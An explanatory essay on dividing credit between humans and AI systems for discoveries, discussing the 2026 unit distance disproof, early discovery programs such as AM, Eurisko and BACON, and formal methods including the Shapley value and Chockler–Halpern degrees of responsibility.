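# Attributing credit between humans and AI in AI-assisted discoveries

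## What does it mean to credit a discovery to a person or an AI system?

Credit for a discovery is recognition for having contributed to it. Hiring, promotion and grants depend on credit, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) calls it the currency of the whole research system. For most of the history of science, only people were candidates for credit. AI systems now write proofs and propose hypotheses, sometimes after a few lines of instruction, and the people involved often disagree about who made the discovery.

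A case from May 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and came to believe that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved him wrong by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The paper listed "OpenAI" as its author and named no person. Gasarch (2026), in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, reported that Lijie Chen had used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof, and suggested that perhaps these three should have been the authors. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, commented on Gasarch's post to object to singling out "humans at the end of the funnel", arguing that the whole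 company had made the result possible. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by nine mathematicians from outside the company, gave a shorter version of the proof and traced its crucial ideas to earlier number theorists.

### Some terms

A model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce new text, including mathematics and computer code. A prompt is the text that the model responds to. It can be one line or many pages, and another model can write it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, so it can take many steps, use tools and act on what it finds.

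The harness is the software that people build around a model to set its tools, its search procedure and how its attempts are scored. Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof after a person or model has written it in Lean's formal language. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, so a person still has to compare the two.

### Credit, responsibility, authorship, priority and ownership

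Responsibility means answering for whether the result is correct. Academic custom has long tied it to credit through authorship, the listing of names on a paper. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), states that authorship "confers credit" and also implies accountability for the published work. Tying the two together made sense while the people who found a result were also best placed to vouch for it.

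When an AI system contributes to a discovery, the contribution and the responsibility for it can fall to different parties. Fortnow (2026) explains in *Authorship in the AI Age* that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics in refusing to list AI tools as authors, because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. A system could therefore supply every idea in a proof and still not be listed as an author. For the people who use the system, blame can be easier to earn than credit. Danaher (2023) points out in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* that on traditional theories negligence is enough to earn blame for a bad outcome, whereas credit for a good one takes something like effort or talent. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes the result as a loss on both sides, because the user carries all of the responsibility but shares the credit with the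 machine. That is hard on a researcher who worked carefully with a model, though it seems about right for someone who publishes a machine's proof without reading it.

Priority means having reached a result first, and by custom it earns the main credit. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide establishing priority into two steps. The discoverer discloses the result, which fixes a date, and then other scientists assess whether it is right and important, which can take years. The date alone does not always decide who gets the credit. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, but the theory carries Darwin's name because of the evidence he assembled in *On the Origin of Species*, and Wallace accepted this.

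Legal ownership follows different principles. A patent office grants or refuses a patent under written rules, and the patent lets its holder exclude others, whereas scientists disclose results so that others will use them. The inventor and the owner can also differ. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that an employment contract may pass an invention to the inventor's employer.

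In the unit distance case, these five things do not all go to the same party. Priority for the disproof goes to OpenAI's result. The company is the author and so is responsible for the proof, though it relied on Sellke, Sawhney and outside mathematicians to check it. The original proof gave no figure for δ, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that it can be about 0.014. He has sole authorship of that improvement but no claim to priority for the disproof. Nobody owns the theorem, and people still disagree about who deserves the credit for it.

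### What an AI system can do at each stage

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, argue that a phrase like "the AI proved the theorem" hides too much. They divide research into four stages: formulating a question, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it. An AI system can contribute a great deal to one stage and nothing to another, and researchers have built scales for grading its contribution.

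Often the question comes from people, as it did with Erdős, but a system can also sharpen a vague question or find its own. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents access to the literature and a scope that ranged from a narrow topic to a whole field, and the agents picked their own problems. When a person does supply the question, its wording can contain part of the answer. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, had thought a little about the unit distance problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A prompt that said to look for a counterexample would therefore have given the model part of the discovery. According to a reader's comment under Gasarch's post, an AI system wrote the actual prompt, which was to prove or disprove the conjecture.

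Finding the answer can take one prompt and one reply, or a long exchange in which a person spots errors and picks the promising directions. After a long enough exchange, even the participants may lose track of who contributed what. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, the computer scientist Kashif Imteyaz says it becomes very hard to separate one's own idea from "the whisper from the agent".

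Agents can also run for a long time with little help. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026. A staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, which places certain zeros of a function on a single line. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of about 42%. It generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers focused on specific gaps.

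People, other models and Lean can all check a proof. Tian and Narayanan insist that checking an idea doesn't change where it came from, so if a model supplied a key lemma and the authors verified it, the lemma is still an AI contribution. But a checker who finds and fixes a broken step has helped solve the problem.

As for explanation, the unit distance model produced its proof in one go, and people then improved the write-up with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outside mathematicians went further. Sawin, for instance, saw that the construction needed only one prime number, where the model had used several. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, calls the original proof completely valid and says people significantly improved it. Tian and Narayanan expect this kind of work to earn a larger share of the credit as machines make results easier to find.

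### Who might claim credit

The person who prompted the model has the most visible claim to credit, but that claim is often weak. Fortnow holds that someone who settles an open problem with a publicly released model is the author, even if it took only one prompt, and should disclose what the model did. But Fortnow also imagines a professor who writes a paper with a student by email, each putting in equal effort, and then learns that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student's name off the paper. Both the student and the lone researcher prompted a model, so prompting cannot be what earns the credit. The difference seems to be that the student had no part in deciding what to ask.

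Experts who guide the work can have a strong claim to a discovery even when they do little of it themselves. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes an agent building scientific software under a physicist's supervision. The agent accounted for most of the working time, but the physicist redesigned the architecture, rejected a patch the agent had offered and identified the correct formula. No agent in the study could have made these interventions in the physicist's place. The paper concludes that credit should depend on how hard a contribution is to replace, not on how much work it involved. This rule is appealing, but it awkwardly makes the physicist's credit depend on which agents were available, since a better agent a year later might be able to make the same three decisions. Experts who only check the work have a weaker claim to the discovery, though Gusev and Bernal Neira call checking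 a large and under-recognized contribution.

Credit could also go to the builders of the model. Fortnow sides with Bubeck on the unit distance paper and compares it to the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. But once a company releases a model, Fortnow treats it as a tool whose makers need not be listed as authors. Release does not change how much the builders' work contributed to a given theorem, so this distinction rests more on custom about tools than on who did what. The harness may have been built by different people. Tian and Narayanan observe that much of a researcher's effort with a harness goes into designing the search space and the tests that attempts must pass, and this design work can contain a good deal of insight into the problem. OpenAI said that its model had no special scaffolding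 for searching through proofs, so harness builders have little claim to credit in that case.

Earlier researchers also have a claim to credit. Alon and colleagues write that the unit distance proof relies crucially on ideas that one may, "at least in retrospect", attribute to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, to Golod and Shafarevich, and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Bubeck himself says, in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Fortnow gives the usual answer, which is to cite these people but not list them as authors. That works when someone can identify the source of an idea. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) doubts that citation can cope with the hundreds or thousands of "hidden" contributors behind a model, including the engineers who chose its training data.

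King would give the AI system itself substantive credit if there were evidence that it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. The system would have a citable identity in the record of contributions rather than authorship, and people would remain the guarantors of the paper. Much of what credit does for a scientist, such as helping to win a job or a grant, does not apply to software. King would still credit the system because leaving it out could give a false account of how the discovery came about.

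### Two reasons for asking

Some people ask who made a discovery because they want to reward the contributors fairly, while others want to learn what AI systems can do unaided. The same answer may not serve both purposes.

Gusev and Bernal Neira imagine that someone types "make progress on curing cancer", lets agents run for three years with automated laboratories, and gets a cure. They say few people outside research would ask who typed the prompt. But anyone who wanted to know what the agents could do would have to ask how much human direction they had during those three years. Human direction covers everything people decide during the work, including the question, the hints, the choice among attempts, and when to stop or go on. Autonomy is the extent to which the system makes those decisions itself over a long piece of work.

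People may deserve little credit for a discovery even if the AI system was not very autonomous. Suppose a person runs a model fifty times on one problem, throws away forty-nine bad proofs and keeps the good one. That person added no mathematics and would get little credit for the theorem. But the system did not work alone, because the person had to tell the good proof from the bad ones.

Failed attempts also matter when estimating a model's ability, but they don't reduce the credit for a success. A mathematician who proves one theorem after failing at twenty others still gets full credit for that theorem. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and afterwards measured how often its models solved this one with varying amounts of computing. Those success rates are evidence of what the models can do, but they don't change who gets credit for the solution. The model's builders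 and earlier number theorists, by contrast, may deserve recognition, but their work doesn't count as help during the run because it was finished before the run began. A mathematician's education doesn't count as help with a proof for the same reason.

The two questions also interfere with each other, because rewards affect what people report. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which presents AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, warns that researchers who expect less credit for AI-assisted results may stop disclosing the assistance. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI earned less trust than people who said nothing. A company that sells models, however, has a reason to overstate the AI's part. King wants evaluators to judge autonomy from the interventions people actually made, "not marketing descriptions", and to count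 the repairs that experts make out of sight. Until evaluators can do this, a university paper and a company announcement may give different accounts of the AI's part in results that came about in much the same way.

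## How was credit argued over before language models?

People argued about who deserved credit for a machine's discoveries long before language models existed. From the 1970s, researchers built programs that proposed mathematical concepts, fitted laws to data, proved theorems and ran biology experiments. Although these programs could work for hours without help, critics asked how much of each discovery the builders had already made when they chose the starting concepts, rules and variables.

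### AM and its rules of thumb

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford to do the part of mathematics that comes before proof. AM defined new concepts and looked for patterns that might be theorems. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One heuristic, for example, was to look for a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, did the one with the best reasons, and added any new tasks that the heuristics produced.

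In about an hour of computing, AM reached the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, and it conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. It reached numbers by loosening the definition of equality, because it had found few examples of equal sets. Under the looser definition, two collections matched if they had the same length. AM could then treat all collections of one length alike, which is roughly the idea of a number.

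Lenat did not steer the runs that the thesis reports, but the heuristics were his. He had gleaned many of them from mathematicians, and he called them "compiled hindsight". In a footnote he set a strict test, under which an idea could count as AM's own discovery only if neither the programmer nor the user had known it beforehand. A programmer who knew it might have built a path to it into the heuristics without realizing, and a user who knew it might have given it away in hints. Numbers and primes fail this test. Lenat thought two ideas had passed. One was the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, though he later learned that Ramanujan had defined the same set in 1915. The other was a use in geometry for Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. AM found that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the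 sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees. Even AM's best ideas needed a person to develop them, and Lenat worked out the theory of the highly divisible numbers by hand.

Lenat also altered AM and ran it again. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth rating, AM made much the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. When he removed equality, AM never reached numbers and instead explored dull variations of its data structures. When he added points, lines, angles and triangles without any new heuristics, AM came up with congruent and similar triangles. The geometry run is good evidence that the heuristics didn't just encode a path to arithmetic. But the run without equality suggests that AM's discoveries depended heavily on Lenat's choice of starting concepts. He could not easily measure what each heuristic contributed, because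 many of them were tangled together in the code.

In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase, who had rebuilt parts of AM, found a human contribution at its most famous step, the one that led to numbers. AM had a procedure that replaced every element of a collection with the same symbol, T, so that any two collections of five things became the same row of five Ts. Lenat named these rows "Numbers". According to Haase, the name connected each row of Ts to all the collections of that size, while AM itself had only a special kind of collection. Haase admits that this could pass for a merely philosophical complaint. But the procedure looks less like a general method of discovery because it could recognize only a handful of patterns fixed in advance, and AM used it just once, to get to numbers.

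Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, argued that much research in artificial intelligence rested on large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was unclear. Their example was the program AM, whose performance was impressive but whose techniques were "somewhat obscure". This matters for credit because nobody can divide it between a program and its author without knowing which parts of the program produced the result.

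Lenat and Brown replied with a new explanation of AM's success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new ones by altering those programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small alterations often gave something meaningful. For instance, a program can define two lists as equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Removing the comparison of elements leaves a test for whether the lists have the same length. On this account, some of the credit for AM's concept of number belongs to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp.

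In *Lenat's AM program*, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987) wrote that more than ten years after AM, researchers still did not understand why it had worked. He counted three different explanations from Lenat and his co-authors and pointed out that nobody had tested any of them rigorously. He guessed that AM's operations for making concepts produced so many interesting ones that a blind search would have done nearly as well. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators had found addition, multiplication and logarithms by brute force. If Dietterich was right, most of the credit belongs to the person who chose the operations and little to the heuristics.

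### Eurisko and the 60/40 split

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also invent and revise its own heuristics. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program had designed the winning fleet for a national wargame tournament in 1981. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

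Eurisko arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missiles. It also exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most other entrants brought about twenty ships with huge guns. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of fast, unarmored ships.

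EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He wrote that, because of this work, the credit for the win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and that neither could have won alone.

Lenat showed no calculation for the figure, which is best read as an informal judgment by one of the two parties. It is hard to reconcile with the sentences that follow it, where he credits Eurisko with all of the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognizing the significance of most of them. He credits himself with recognizing the significance of the rest, and with catching mistakes that Eurisko would have taken an "inordinate" amount of time to correct. Eurisko's share would be well above 40% if measured by a count of ideas. Lenat seems to have been weighing something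 else, perhaps how badly the project needed him before the July tournament.

A forum comment in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* argues that giving Eurisko even 40% of the credit is probably too generous, because Lenat was promoting his software and Eurisko was a tool for running simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Lenat did have that motive, but nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. He started the program with a fleet close to the one the game's designers believed was best, based on their own computer model, and the winning design was nothing like it. Lenat's morning edits may have steered the search, but he is very unlikely to have had the winning fleet in mind beforehand.

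This is also why Eurisko's fleet is a better case for crediting the machine than AM's numbers. Lenat acknowledged that AM's heuristics might have seemed natural only because they encoded mathematics people already knew, although he did not believe it. The wargame carried less of this risk because the concepts Lenat typed in came from rulebooks sold in hobby shops, and few people had explored what the rules allowed.

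### BACON and the choice of variables

Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon built the BACON programs, which used a few simple heuristics to search for equations that fitted tables of measurements from physics and chemistry. If two quantities rose together, BACON computed their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If a combination stayed constant, BACON had found a law.

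Kepler's third law is a good example. It relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P). The table uses modern values, with Earth's distance and year as the units.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

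A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the first step is to try D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the second step is to multiply it by D, which gives D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the third step is to multiply those two. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet. Finding the law this way requires no knowledge of astronomy.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that people had done the hard part before BACON started. Kepler took thirteen years to find the law, but they thought it might have taken him a few hours if someone had given him a list with one distance and one period for each planet and told him to find a formula connecting the two. Kepler had to work out which quantities belonged together, and he had earlier tried to explain the planets' distances by nesting regular solids inside one another.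 BACON's table contained only the relevant quantities. Chalmers and his colleagues argued that in much of artificial intelligence, too, people decided how to represent a problem and the program then got the credit for solving it.

King defends BACON on narrower grounds. He argues that it mattered because it gave a computational account of part of scientific discovery, at least in restricted domains, not because of the rediscoveries themselves. This is a reasonable defense of BACON as a theory of how people find laws, but it leaves most of the objection about credit unanswered. The builders knew which two columns to supply because Kepler had already found the law, whereas a scientist working in a new field may well pick the wrong two variables.

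### Two cases where the machine's part was easier to isolate

The machine's part is easier to separate when people set up the problem before anyone knew the answer. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them allow the terms of a sum to be reordered and regrouped. The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, where n means "not" and + means "or". Mathematicians failed to settle the question for about sixty years. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that the three equations are enough.

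Robbins could not have chosen those equations to suit a proof that nobody had. Nor could McCune have hidden the proof in EQP's rules, even by accident, which was Lenat's worry about AM. The proof was also short enough for people to check line by line. Steve Winker had given EQP an easier target by showing that it would be enough to prove that certain special elements always exist, and McCune chose the search strategy and its limits. Both contributions can be described exactly, and neither contains the chain of equations that EQP found. The case for crediting the program with that chain is therefore strong, though Winker and McCune get the credit for making the search feasible.

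In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported on Adam, a robot scientist. Biologists knew of enzymes in yeast but not which genes encoded them. Adam formed hypotheses about the genes responsible, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, grew the yeast with laboratory robots and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King's team then confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

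Adam's part is easier to isolate than AM's because its background knowledge and hypotheses were written in logic, so the builders could list what they had put in. They also kept a formal record linking 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth to the experiments and hypotheses. King, Adam's builder, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through such a cycle. Adam does seem to meet most of his conditions for crediting an AI system, since it produced the hypotheses, chose the experiments and interpreted the results.

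The objection about representation still applies to Adam in a weaker form. Its builders gave it a model of yeast metabolism and decided that every hypothesis would link a gene to an enzyme. It had no way to determine that this was the wrong kind of question. But they did not know which gene was the right one, whereas BACON's builders already knew Kepler's law.

People still have to do this kind of setup when they use language models. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for example, use language models to write programs, but people write the tests that score those programs. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) expects framing problems to become a more valuable part of mathematics as machines take over routine work. The older cases suggest that how much credit framing earns should depend on whether the problem had already been solved. Choosing the right variables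 for an unsolved problem can be a large part of the discovery, but choosing them for BACON only required knowing what Kepler had found.

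## Can credit for a joint result be divided into shares?

Lenat gave no method for splitting the credit 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, but such methods exist. Most start with a counterfactual estimate of how much worse the result would have been without a given contributor. King's condition that a discovery would probably not have happened without the AI system is also counterfactual.

### Removing one contributor at a time

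Suppose a mathematician alone would have a 0.1 chance of solving an open problem, an AI system alone would have a 0.2 chance, and the two together would have a 0.9 chance. Removing the mathematician lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.2, so by this measure the mathematician's contribution is 0.7. Removing the AI lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1, so the AI's contribution is 0.8. These contributions add up to 1.5, more than the 0.9 there was to share, because most of the pair's chance of success depends on both of them and is counted twice.

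One could scale down both figures until they add up to 0.9, which gives 0.42 and 0.48. This fails when either contributor alone would have been enough. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Without either one, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so the test gives each of them zero, and rescaling leaves both at zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it would also arise if two companies' models proved the same theorem in the same week.

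Double counting can also give people bad incentives. Sempere describes two donors with $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, or separate projects that produce 10 units each. A donor who wants the largest counterfactual impact will choose the joint project, because each donor can claim all 15 units, even though separate projects would produce 20 in total. Laboratories that earned credit in this way would have a reason to join projects where everyone was indispensable, even if they could achieve more apart.

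### Causes that interact

Some writers think the question of how to divide credit is itself at fault, not just the test that produces the double counting. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, considers two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin, a geneticist, was arguing against attempts to say how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from genes and how much from environment. He held that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to give each one a number for its part in a single event.

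In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober used physics to show when such a division does make sense. If gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, each produces the acceleration it would have produced alone, and the total acceleration is the sum of the two. Genes and environment are different, because a plant with genes and no environment does not grow.

AI-assisted research contains both kinds of case. If two agents each check half of a long list of possibilities, their contributions add up. But if a mathematician reduces a problem to a simpler one and a model then solves the simpler one, the value of each contribution depends on the other. In the invented example, the mathematician adds 0.1 without the AI and 0.7 with it, so no single number measures the mathematician's contribution.

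Scientists often avoid this problem by studying many cases and asking how much of the variation each factor explains. One could do the same with a hundred research projects that used different people and different models. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. If all hundred projects had equally expert mathematicians, any differences in success would come from the models or from luck. Human direction would seem to explain none of the variation, even if every project would have failed without an expert. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that neither of two entangled causes deserves particular credit in a single case, and argues that this statistical method is a poor measure of causes even across a population.

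These arguments are strong against anyone who claims to have discovered that an AI system did 60% of a proof, but weaker against people who only want a fair rule for dividing a reward. Such a rule can be fair even if the shares don't correspond to any fact about who caused what.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the best-known rule of this kind in the early 1950s. It treats the contributors as if they joined a project one at a time. Each contributor's credit is the amount by which the chance of success rises when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With two contributors, there are only two orders. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

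| Order of joining | Mathematician adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician, then AI | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| AI, then mathematician | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The shares now add up to 0.9. A quicker way to calculate them is to start with what each could have achieved alone, which is 0.1 for the mathematician and 0.2 for the AI. That leaves 0.6 that they could achieve only together. Each one's Shapley value is their solo amount plus half of the 0.6.

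The equal split is where Lewontin's objection applies. Nothing in the proof makes half of that 0.6 the mathematician's doing. The split follows from four rules about fairness:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors who would make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- Someone who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If a project consists of separate parts, a person's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts.

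Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. It gives Newton and Leibniz half each, which seems much better than zero. It also ignores who joined last, so a contributor cannot claim the whole result by waiting until everyone else has finished. But the rules don't account for effort or difficulty. If the mathematician spent ten years on an idea that the AI then completed in an hour, the Shapley value would still split the 0.6 evenly between them.

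The shares also depend on who is counted as a contributor. Suppose the chance of solving the invented problem is 0 without some earlier work, and also 0 if neither the mathematician nor the AI takes up the problem. If the earlier authors count as a third contributor, they split the 0.1 equally with the mathematician and the 0.2 equally with the AI, because both amounts depended on their work. All three split the 0.6 equally. The mathematician ends up with 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, the AI with 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, and the earlier authors with 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35, the largest share, although they never worked on the problem.

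The division also depends on whether the earlier authors count as one party or several. The nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof traced its ideas to three groups of number theorists, seven people in all. The table shows how the invented example changes if every group, or every person, is indispensable.

| How the earlier authors count | Mathematician | AI | Earlier authors in total |
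|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| As one party | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| As three groups | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.585 |
| As seven people | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.729 |

A contributor's share can depend on how the other contributors are counted, even when the work stays the same. Sempere found this effect in a made-up vaccination campaign, where a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 extra people. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one party, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

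Nobody could list everyone who contributed to a result produced with a language model. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that models combine patterns from huge numbers of documents without keeping citation links to them, so the people who originated an idea may go uncredited. Leaving these people out is reasonable when judging what the model can do, but not when recognizing everyone who made the result possible.

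The other inputs are no easier to obtain, because a discovery happens once and nobody observes the 0.1, the 0.2 or the 0.9. Estimating them would take repeated runs with one contributor missing. Each extra contributor doubles the number of groups to test, so ten contributors can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead measure how far a contributor was from being decisive. They use "responsibility" to mean a degree of causal involvement, which is separate from answering for whether a result is correct. A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. If the contributor was not a cause, the degree is 0.

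The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six is decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

Suppose two agents, working separately, each find a complete proof of the same theorem. Removing either proof leaves the theorem proved, so the simple counterfactual test gives neither agent any credit. But one change, removing the second agent's proof, would make the result depend on the first agent, so the first agent has degree 1/2. By the same reasoning, so does the second. The Shapley value also gives them half each.

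The two methods can give different results if one agent finishes first. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model that records only who threw gives each child 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0. Similarly, if the first agent's proof ended the search before the second agent had finished, the second agent would get 0. This is close to the custom of priority, except that the first finder gets only half because a substitute was available. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether arriving first matters, which is often what people in a priority dispute disagree about.

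Degrees of responsibility are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. In the six-to-five election they add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later treatment of the same idea, stresses that they do not behave like probabilities. In its example, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, all cast for the same candidate. The first has degree 1 and the second has 1/2. If a mathematician and an AI were both necessary for a proof, each would have degree 1. This is a sensible way to record that neither was dispensable, but it does not determine how to divide prize money.

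Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what people knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but because none of them knew who had the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10. A similar calculation would apply to ten agents who each try a different approach to a problem when exactly one can work and nobody knows which. Scientific credit usually goes to whoever took the approach that worked. For judging ability, the expected figure of 1/10 is often more useful, because the other nine agents may have been equally good but unlucky.

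### Should papers state a percentage?

Tian and Narayanan consider whether papers should state the human and machine shares of the work, and call such a split "extremely difficult to quantify, and also unnecessary". A percentage means little until someone says what it measures, because time spent, length of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can all give different answers, as they did for Eurisko. The contributions also depend on each other, since a person's reduction may make an AI's lemma possible, which may in turn make the rest of the person's proof possible.

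The Shapley value meets the first objection because what it measures is exactly defined. It meets the second only by convention, and in practice its inputs would be guesses. In the invented example, a paper could report that the work was 56% AI, but readers still wouldn't know what the AI had done. Tian and Narayanan want authors to describe the parts that AI helped to develop, such as a lemma or a construction. A short lemma can deserve prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. When a long exchange has mixed the contributions too thoroughly to separate, they recommend describing each side's role in the paper as a whole. They say they are not trying to allocate credit, so their argument is about what papers should report and leaves open whether credit can be divided into shares.

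When a discovery earns money, however, someone has to divide the money. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose recording every step of AI-run research and letting software pay out fractions of any income. In their example, a licensing fee goes to whoever supplied the data, a payment for computing goes to the model's developer, and the main reward goes to the human expert who set the agents' constraints. They concede that calculating exactly what each input added may not be tractable, and they call for research on substitutes. For long-term credit, they suggest mapping which results build on which and applying PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

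A graph like this would show that people use a result, but a widely used result can still be easy to replace. The example also assigns the main reward before any calculation. That may be fine for royalties, because a contract can set percentages in advance without anyone believing that they measure causal contributions. But that doesn't justify printing the same percentages in a paper as an account of who made the discovery.

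### Credit for being hard to replace

*Physics Is All You Need?* proposes that credit should depend on how hard a contribution is to replace, a rule based on a single project. The physicist Nhat-Minh Nguyen supervised a coding agent for 57 sessions over 12 working days and recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone, and Nguyen sped up two more by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size. But the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients in a program that could never have worked, because its structure assumed that a damping effect was the same in every direction. When Nguyen asked it to reconsider the structure without saying what was wrong, it kept the design. After Nguyen explained that the damping depends on direction and proposed a redesign, the agent carried it out in one session. Errors in the affected outputs fell from 8–86% to about 1–2%.

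This rule rests on a one-sided comparison. Nguyen argues that any sufficiently capable agent could have fixed the routine bugs, but does not ask whether another physicist could have supplied the redesign. The existing program the agent worked from already contained a version with direction-dependent damping, so other specialists knew about the effect. Compared with them, Nguyen may have been about as replaceable as the agent.

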